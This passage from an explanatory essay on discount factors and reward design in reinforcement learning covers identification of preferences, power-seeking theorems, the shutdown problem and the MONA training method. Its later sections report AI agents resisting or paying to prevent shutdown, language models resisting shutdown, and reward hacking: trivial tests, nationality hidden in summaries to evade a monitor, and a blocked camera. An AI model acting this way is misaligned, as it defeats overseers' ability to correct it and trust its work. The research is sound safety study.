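The last failure is less serious in practice than it sounds, because it disappears in a finite environment if we consider only deterministic policies. There are finitely many of these, so a large enough finite weight on safety ranks them all correctly. No finite weight works for all randomized policies, because they can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts.

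A designer can also use several rewards and set a minimum return for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room example, suppose red has a reward of 1 in the left room and −1/γ in the right. "Always red" and "always blue" then have a return of 0, while one mixed policy has a positive return and the other a negative one. Requiring a return of at least 0 from both this reward and its negative leaves only the two policies that Alice wants.

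### Caution about the total

A risk-averse agent might apply a concave function, such as a square root, to its return. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1, with γ = 0.9, and we want a new Markov reward whose return is always the square root of the original return. Taking the second action forever originally had a return of 10, so its new return must be √10, or about 3.16, which requires a reward of 0.316 per step. Taking the second action once and then the first action forever originally had a return of 1, so its new return should also be 1, but the new reward gives only 0.316.

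Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, the return from one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the return from the other. The two rewards therefore also rank all gambles in the same order. So changing the Markov reward cannot make the agent more cautious about the total, or make it prefer fresh coins to a single coin, without also changing its preferences between outcomes that are sure to happen.

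A third action with a reward of 0.3 illustrates the proof. At γ ≥ 0.5, some sequence of 0s and 1s has exactly the same return as a reward of 0.3 at every step. The new reward function must preserve this tie, so it must place the third action's reward 30 per cent of the way from the first action's to the second's. The same argument fixes the reward of every other action.

Skalse and Abate weren't sure whether the condition on γ was necessary, but some condition of this kind is. At γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all sequences in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, because the first step at which two sequences differ always determines which ranks higher. Yet neither set of rewards is a rescaling of the other. Designers rarely use a γ this low.

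### Being able to go back

The instruction "always be able to return to the start" is about what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them with a reward that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can step into a side room. Entering is worth 1, but the robot loses 3 if the place it enters has no way back. In one building the door opens from the inside, so entering and staying is worth 1, better than never entering. In another building the door locks behind the robot, so the same policy is worth −2, worse than never entering. The policy produces the same sequence of states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward must give it the same value in both. Adding a reward for coming back out would change the task, because the robot only has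 to be able to leave.

An ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but no single ordinary reward can express the task in all environments unless its dependence on the transitions doesn't affect how policies rank. To penalise the rooms that lock, a designer must first know which rooms those are, but reinforcement learning is useful largely because it works in unknown environments.

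Abel and colleagues had also found a task that a reward can express in each of two environments, although no single reward works in both. This example works only if rewards depend on the state alone. Rewarding the correct actions would solve it, but would not solve the robot's problem.

Skalse and Abate outline an algorithm for many modal tasks but did not test it. While learning its main task, the agent also learns to estimate how well it could reach the start from each state, and it uses this estimate to calculate the reward.

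### Work and play

Even a simple sum of objectives with different discount factors can produce preferences that no discounted Markov reward expresses. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at γ = 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at γ = 0.9.

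| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same four values and plays again, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans. Mixtures of discount factors usually cause this kind of reversal.

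Pitis proves that no choice of weights or of a combined discount factor avoids the problem. He assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum, with weights w₁ and w₂. Take two plans for tomorrow onwards whose values differ by D₁ on the first objective and D₂ on the second. Tomorrow the combined difference is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. Today each part shrinks by its own factor, and dynamic consistency requires the total to shrink by a single factor γ:

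w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

γ must equal γ₁ when the plans differ only on the first objective and γ₂ when they differ only on the second, so the objectives can have different discount factors only if the weights change.

His remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. This makes the reward for play depend on the past, but the agent only has to remember one number per objective. In this example, knowing the date is enough to work out the weights, because they shrink by the same factors every day. The remedy therefore ties the weights to dates, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires of any consistent agent.

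If the agent stays consistent, its preferences on the first day largely determine what it does later. Relative to work, play loses four ninths of its weight each day, so after ten days less than 0.3 per cent of that weight remains. Pitis thought that later selves, or later generations, shouldn't have to follow their ancestors' preferences for ever. As a compromise, he proposed mixing the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step, giving the inherited ones a share η. He tested this on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play. At η = 1 it plays once and then works for ever, which the first self values at 3.20. At η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. The first self values this only about 3 per cent less, but the agent no longer keeps strictly to its original plan.

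### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to all these examples is that the designer chose too small a state. In the two-room example, adding the last button pressed to the state is enough to express the preference. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses the same button as before, "always red" and "always blue" are both worth 9 at γ = 0.9, and the mixed policies are worth 0.

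How much the state has to record depends on the goal:

| Goal | What the state must add |
|---|---|
| Same button in both rooms | The last button |
| Square root of the return | The return so far and the date |
| Work and play with two discount factors | The date, or one weight per objective |
| Help the worse-off dog, judged by expected returns | No record of the past is enough |
| Always have a way back, in any building | Facts about the doors |

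No amount of memory lets a reward express the dog carer's preference, because that preference depends on each dog's expected return. Suppose the carer tosses a coin once and then feeds the winning dog for ever. Each dog has an expected return of 5, so the rule ranks the toss above feeding either dog for certain. Any expected utility, even one that depends on the whole history, values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, so it can't rank the toss above both. A carer who wants the dogs to eat equally in every run has a different goal, which a reward can express if it depends on a count of past meals.

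The robot's history is the same in both buildings until it tries the door. It would have to know how the doors work before it went in.

Even where adding memory to the state works, it can require very many states. With four states and three actions, there are 12 state-action pairs at each step and up to about 62 billion histories after ten steps. An agent whose state records everything never visits the same state twice, so it can't learn from experience unless it can recognise which histories are similar. Abel and colleagues gave this as one reason to study Markov rewards. Another was that Alice usually has to work with the states she is given.

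A short record can also take many values. With rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.9, the return so far has over a million possible values after 20 steps, so a program has to round it or learn to generalise. Researchers call an agent "stock-augmented" if it keeps such a running total. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) combine a running total with methods that learn the whole distribution of returns, which allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. For example, an agent that wants a return between 4 and 6 and has just received 1 needs between 3 and 5 more, which at γ = 0.9 is a return between 3.33 and 5.56 counted from the next step. The agent has to store only these two limits, which it updates at every step.

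Skalse and Abate discuss the extreme case of a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and all rewards stop at the ends of the branches. In such an environment, a Markov reward can express any function of the return. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the tree to write that reward, and it wouldn't produce the same behaviour in another environment.

With unlimited memory, the claim that every goal is a reward also becomes nearly empty. Suppose an agent has chosen Steady every day for a month. A reward of 1 for choosing Steady on each of those days fits this record, and the reward for tomorrow could make either Steady or Invest best. So if we know only that the agent maximises some history-dependent reward, we can't predict its next choice. The unlimited-memory claim still excludes a few goals, such as the carer's. A claim that an agent has a Markov reward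 on a particular small set of states, with one γ, excludes far more, so evidence can count against it.

### Other ways to specify a goal

A designer can also give up the discounted sum. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can.

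They found no clear winner. Each of the following can express a task that the other four can't:

- average reward
- a discounted reward with a bonus that depends on the policy itself, such as one for randomness
- a nonlinear function of the expected return
- a reward machine, which is a small memory with finitely many states that determines which reward function applies at each step
- linear temporal logic, which states the goal as a formula built from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and ranks policies by the probability that the formula comes true

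The goal of visiting Rome infinitely often, written "always, eventually, Rome", shows what temporal logic adds. Suppose that on each day in Paris an agent travels to Rome with probability p, and that it returns the next day. It visits Rome infinitely often with probability 1 if p is above 0, and with probability 0 if p is 0. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted value changes continuously with p. So if the value is the same for every p above 0, it must also be the same at p = 0, and adding memory does not change this.

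Some of the 17 formalisms, such as an arbitrary function from whole trajectories to numbers, can express everything that many of the others can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general, and they advise designers to choose according to the task. They add that many methods for learning a reward from people's judgements assign a number to each transition. These methods assume that a Markov reward can express what people want, and they will return one even when it can't.

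## 1994 to 2026: reading goals from behaviour, and predicting behaviour from patience

Even when a discounted Markov reward describes what an agent wants, an observer may be unable to tell which reward it is from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an observer sees an agent choose Steady over Invest, and knows what each plan delivers but not how much the agent values it. If Invest's deliveries are worth twice as much to the agent as Steady's, the agent's γ must be below 0.933. But a patient agent, with γ = 0.99, would also choose Steady if Invest's deliveries were worth less than about 1.1 times as much to it as Steady's.

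Watching an agent make more choices in the same environment may not reveal its discount factor, γ. For any γ below 1, Pitis's optimizing MDP has rewards that make the same actions optimal. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data fit several models equally well. Rawat describes identification as the defining challenge in recovering preferences from observed choices.

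### What choices reveal about γ

Economists have studied the problem in dynamic discrete choice models, in which people repeatedly choose among a few actions, partly at random. The observer can estimate how often people take each action in each state and where each action leads. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), John Rust showed in 1994 that such data do not determine the discount factor without further restrictions. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs.

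A short derivation shows why, for an agent that follows the exponential rule with β = 1. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability p(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) is the value of the action and V(s) the value of the state. Taking logarithms and writing Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] gives

r(s,a) = ln p(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the probabilities and the transitions but not V. Substituting any γ below 1 and any numbers V(s) into the right side gives a reward function that leads to exactly the observed choices. If V is 0 everywhere, the reward is ln p(a|s), which explains the behaviour at every γ.

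Economists usually narrow the possibilities by setting the reward for one action to 0 in every state. For each γ, this leaves only one reward function, but γ itself can still be anything. Suppose Sam parties on 80 per cent of the weekends when he is healthy and 30 per cent of those when he is sick, and the observer sets the reward for relaxing to 0:

| Assumed γ | Reward for partying when healthy | Reward for partying when sick |
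|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. With γ = 0, Sam stays at home when sick because he dislikes partying while sick. With γ = 0.99, he slightly enjoys partying while sick but stays at home to recover.

Setting one reward to 0 is also a substantive assumption, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). Adding the same amount to the reward of every action in one state doesn't change a one-off choice, but in a repeated choice it makes that state more attractive, which affects the value of every action that leads there. In Sam's case, the observer has assumed that relaxing is equally rewarding whether Sam is healthy or sick, but the original example gave it a reward of 7 when healthy and 0 when sick.

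To find γ, the observer needs something that changes the consequences of an action but not how much the agent enjoys it. Suppose a drug makes Sam's health independent of how he spends his weekends, without changing how much he enjoys a party. If his γ is 0, he will still party on 30 per cent of sick weekends. That will rise to 48 per cent if his γ is 0.9, and to 51 per cent if it is 0.99. The observer can therefore infer γ from Sam's response, but would need many hundreds of sick weekends to tell 0.9 from 0.99.

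The assumption that enjoyment stays the same is an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) recommends placing such restrictions directly on the rewards. Magnac and Thesmar's condition instead concerned a comparison between taking some action now and a reference action next, and taking the reference action twice. According to the 2018 paper, their condition has limited practical use because the comparison rarely matches a choice that economists have intuitions about.

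*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* uses restrictions on the shape of the payoffs instead. A simple restriction on sign can also help. For example, an observer who is sure that Sam doesn't enjoy partying more than resting when sick can rule out any γ above about 0.96.

All of this is consistent with Koopmans's result that each preference satisfying his postulates has exactly one discount factor. An observer who could offer such an agent any choice of programmes could measure γ, but someone who watches Sam sees him choose only among the options his situation offers.

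### Equivalent rewards and the wrong γ

The derivation leaves part of the reward unknown, namely V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. This is the expected value of Ng and colleagues' shaping term, γφ(s′) − φ(s), with φ = −V. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so an observer can't detect it in the behaviour of an agent that chooses by comparing values.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer rewards from behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) list all the changes to the rewards that preserve the ranking of all policies: shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward. Because the shaping term contains γ, an observer who assumes the wrong γ treats the wrong rewards as equivalent.

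Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the left of two rooms. The person therefore stays in the left room. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.91 can explain this behaviour with the correct reward plus 0.91φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is 1,000 in the right room and 0 in the left. The extra term adds 910 for entering the right room, −90 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving it.

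At γ = 0.91, the penalties for staying in the right room cancel the 910 for entering, so moving there for good is worth 0. Staying left is worth 11.1, which fits what the person does. But at the person's real γ, the penalties total only 810, so moving right for good is worth 100, while staying left is worth 10. A machine that used the inferred reward with the person's real γ would leave the room the person wants to be in.

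Skalse and Abate prove that assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to such errors in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the assumed γ is wrong at all, no method can guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one. This is because two large shaping terms with opposite signs can have nearly opposite effects on the ranking at another γ, so any single guess must be at least about 0.5 away from one of the resulting rewards. The theorem covers agents that always choose optimally, follow the exponential rule, or get a bonus for randomness.

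Errors in the assumed transition probabilities are just as dangerous. A wrong β is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the example needs rewards as extreme as 910 and −1,000 to explain why someone sits in a room. Restricting the rewards can prevent such extremes. If the observer fixes the reward for relaxing at 0, raising the assumed γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes Sam's estimated rewards only from 1.86 to 1.87 and from −0.09 to −0.08. Skalse and Abate also suggest limiting the rewards that an algorithm may consider, but the true reward must be among those allowed. They note that published estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely, and the table for Sam shows that a large error in γ matters even when the reward for relaxing is fixed at 0.

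Even an observer who knows γ exactly can't recover the full ranking of policies from optimal behaviour alone, as the optimizing MDP shows. Skalse and Abate left open whether their theorem has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies what an observer can infer about the rewards of hyperbolic discounters from their behaviour.

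### Predicting behaviour without knowing the rewards

The opposite problem is to predict what an agent will do when we know that it is patient but not what it wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argue that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and therefore to avoid being switched off, which would leave the agent with no options.

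They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of possible reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

The expectation is over the reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can't come back. Each room has two corners between which it can move. In the right room it can also stay in either corner, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A corner in the right room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of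 two corners and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. The lower left corner has a power of

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ),

or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. If the upper corner is the better one, the agent can be there only every second step.

These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards. Someone certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down would give the shutdown state the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also use an argument that works for any reward function. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the corresponding states in the two rooms makes going right better, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, at least as many favour right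 as left.

### Why a γ near 1 matters

The swap works at every γ, but it requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another. A smaller graph without such a copy shows the effect of patience. An agent can switch itself off for good, or enter a hall and go from there to room A or room B, where it stays for ever. Switching off is better when

r(off) > (1−γ) r(hall) + γ max( r(A), r(B) ).

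There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four states. Switching off is best in 12 of them at γ = 0.2, in 10 at γ = 0.4, and in 8 at γ = 0.9. A very impatient agent compares being off with being in the hall, so switching off is best half the time, whereas a patient agent compares being off with the better of two rooms, so switching off is best a third of the time. If the hall led to ten rooms, switching off would be best in one arrangement in eleven for γ close enough to 1, but in half of them for γ close to 0.

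Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable theorem therefore concerns agents that maximise average reward. The hall no longer matters to such an agent, so only the places where it could end up need comparing. If there are at least three states in which the agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most arrangements of rewards make it best to end up somewhere else.

They illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If going left would immediately kill the player, that move leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most ways of rewarding the game's states, an agent that maximises average reward should not go left, even though few of these rewards resemble the game's usual score.

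Blackwell's theorem extends the same kind of conclusion to discounting agents if γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that power changes continuously as γ approaches 1. They left it to later work to connect how often an action is optimal at γ = 1 with how often it is optimal when γ is just below 1.

More power doesn't always mean a better choice. In one example, an agent can take a road with a power of 3/4 or another with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the road with less power is optimal two thirds of the time, because the other road is a detour for most goals. The theorem about average reward covers where an agent will end up, not which states it will avoid on the way, so a robot may well pause in the middle of a room even though for most rewards it shouldn't stay there for ever.

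### Whether the count predicts trained agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about the agents people will build by counting rearranged rewards. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state at most 2. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it chooses shutdown. The count matters only if training could easily have produced the other arrangements.

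Thorstad compares this to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that their count weights every rearrangement equally, although some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that designers may still find it hard to choose one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The dispute is therefore about training, which their model leaves out.

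For a second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, such as counting different sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If we replace "off" with eight dream states in the graph with the hall, the best final state is in Dreamland in 80 per cent of arrangements when γ is close to 1. If Turner and colleagues accept this as a prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, they give up the assumption that rewards can be freely rearranged, on which the original count depends.

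This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the count as a probability, because a modeller can change the count by describing one outcome as several. The theorem is still true, since it is only about arrangements. A designer who has no other information about an agent's rewards can still treat it as a warning, but one who knows something about them should use that knowledge instead.

Trained agents also rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses this by showing that a similar count applies to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, which includes agents that often choose badly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that learned policies tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar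 as they optimise the reward used in training. This answers the objection about optimality but not Thorstad's first objection, because "most settings" is again a count.

An agent's limits also affect which options give it more power. Turner and colleagues describe a branch that leads to three final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). Another branch leads to two final states that the agent can find easily. A real agent that learns by trial has more power in the second branch, although an ideal planner would have more in the first.

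Gaining power in this technical sense needn't harm anyone. As Thorstad points out, an agent may want to be able to achieve its goals because it wants to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm others, but don't prove it. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Paying to influence the shutdown button

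Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) starts from an agent's own preferences, so it avoids the question of how to count reward functions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the set-up, in which the agent can press a shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Each action changes the probability of shutdown, and the agent predicts the lottery it would face if the button were pressed and the one it would face if it were not. If it prefers the unpressed lottery, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it prefers the pressed lottery, it will press the button itself.

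The result depends on six assumptions, including a weakened form of the independence axiom. Another is that the agent plans by backward induction, working out its later choices before its earlier ones. The agent must also care only about the lotteries that result, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thornley also proved that more patient agents will pay more to influence whether they are shut down. The arithmetic is simple for a discounting agent. Suppose it earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and an operator will press the button at the end of the current step. Staying on is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), so this is the most that the agent will give up now to stop the operator:

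| γ | Highest price, in steps of reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up almost a full step's reward to lower the chance of shutdown by one percentage point. If it instead lost 1 per step while running, it would give up just as much to raise the chance that the operator presses the button by one point. A more patient agent would give up more to influence shutdown, but the rewards determine whether it tries to prevent shutdown or bring it about.

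A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by building an agent that violates one of its assumptions. For example, a penalty for tampering makes the agent care about the tampering itself. The penalty must exceed γ/(1−γ) to work in this example, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a penalty about ten times as large. Thornley has since proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it violates the completeness axiom. An agent that simply maximises a discounted sum cannot lack preferences in this way, because the sum ranks every pair of futures.

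*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish which reports that unfinished tasks lead some advanced language models to resist shutdown. This result does not measure the models' patience because, as with Sam, the same behaviour could come from a long horizon or from a strong immediate reward for finishing the task.

### Training with a horizon of one step

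If patience gives an agent reasons to manipulate its future, a designer could train it with a very low γ. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *MONA* as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which amounts to γ = 0. An overseer adds to that reward based on how useful the action seems for the future.

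The approval works like the rewards in Pitis's optimizing MDP, which include the value of everything that follows, so an agent with γ = 0 can act well. The agent can therefore carry out long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer considers promising. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the training, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

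They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two language tasks, both methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same rewards.

| Task | Ordinary training | One-step training with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them | Lower training reward, but better programs on separate tests |
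| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The loan task shows how subtle such a strategy can be. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an otherwise identical English applicant. This model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the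 applications, whereas the model with one-step training did as well as before.

The monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. The programming task was also somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments show that a short horizon can prevent a particular kind of failure, but not how often that failure occurs in ordinary use.

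The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, even though it still looked only one step ahead, because the approval now reflected future rewards.

They varied the horizon in the camera task, a small grid in which a box in the hole gives a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. With a longer horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera, because the horizon then included the reward for the second box. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating, but a designer who can't recognise cheating would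 have trouble finding that horizon.

It is hard to tell from these results how much one-step training reduces performance. It gave a lower training reward in both language tasks, but part of the reward under ordinary training came from cheating, and one-step training produced better programs. The loss would be larger where the best strategy is one that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move in a game of Go that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent with one-step training would have had little chance of learning it.

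For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and advised closer monitoring instead. The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Training with a γ of 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted agent either. It gives no reward for setting up a later deception, but a model may still pursue longer-term aims that it acquired in some other way.
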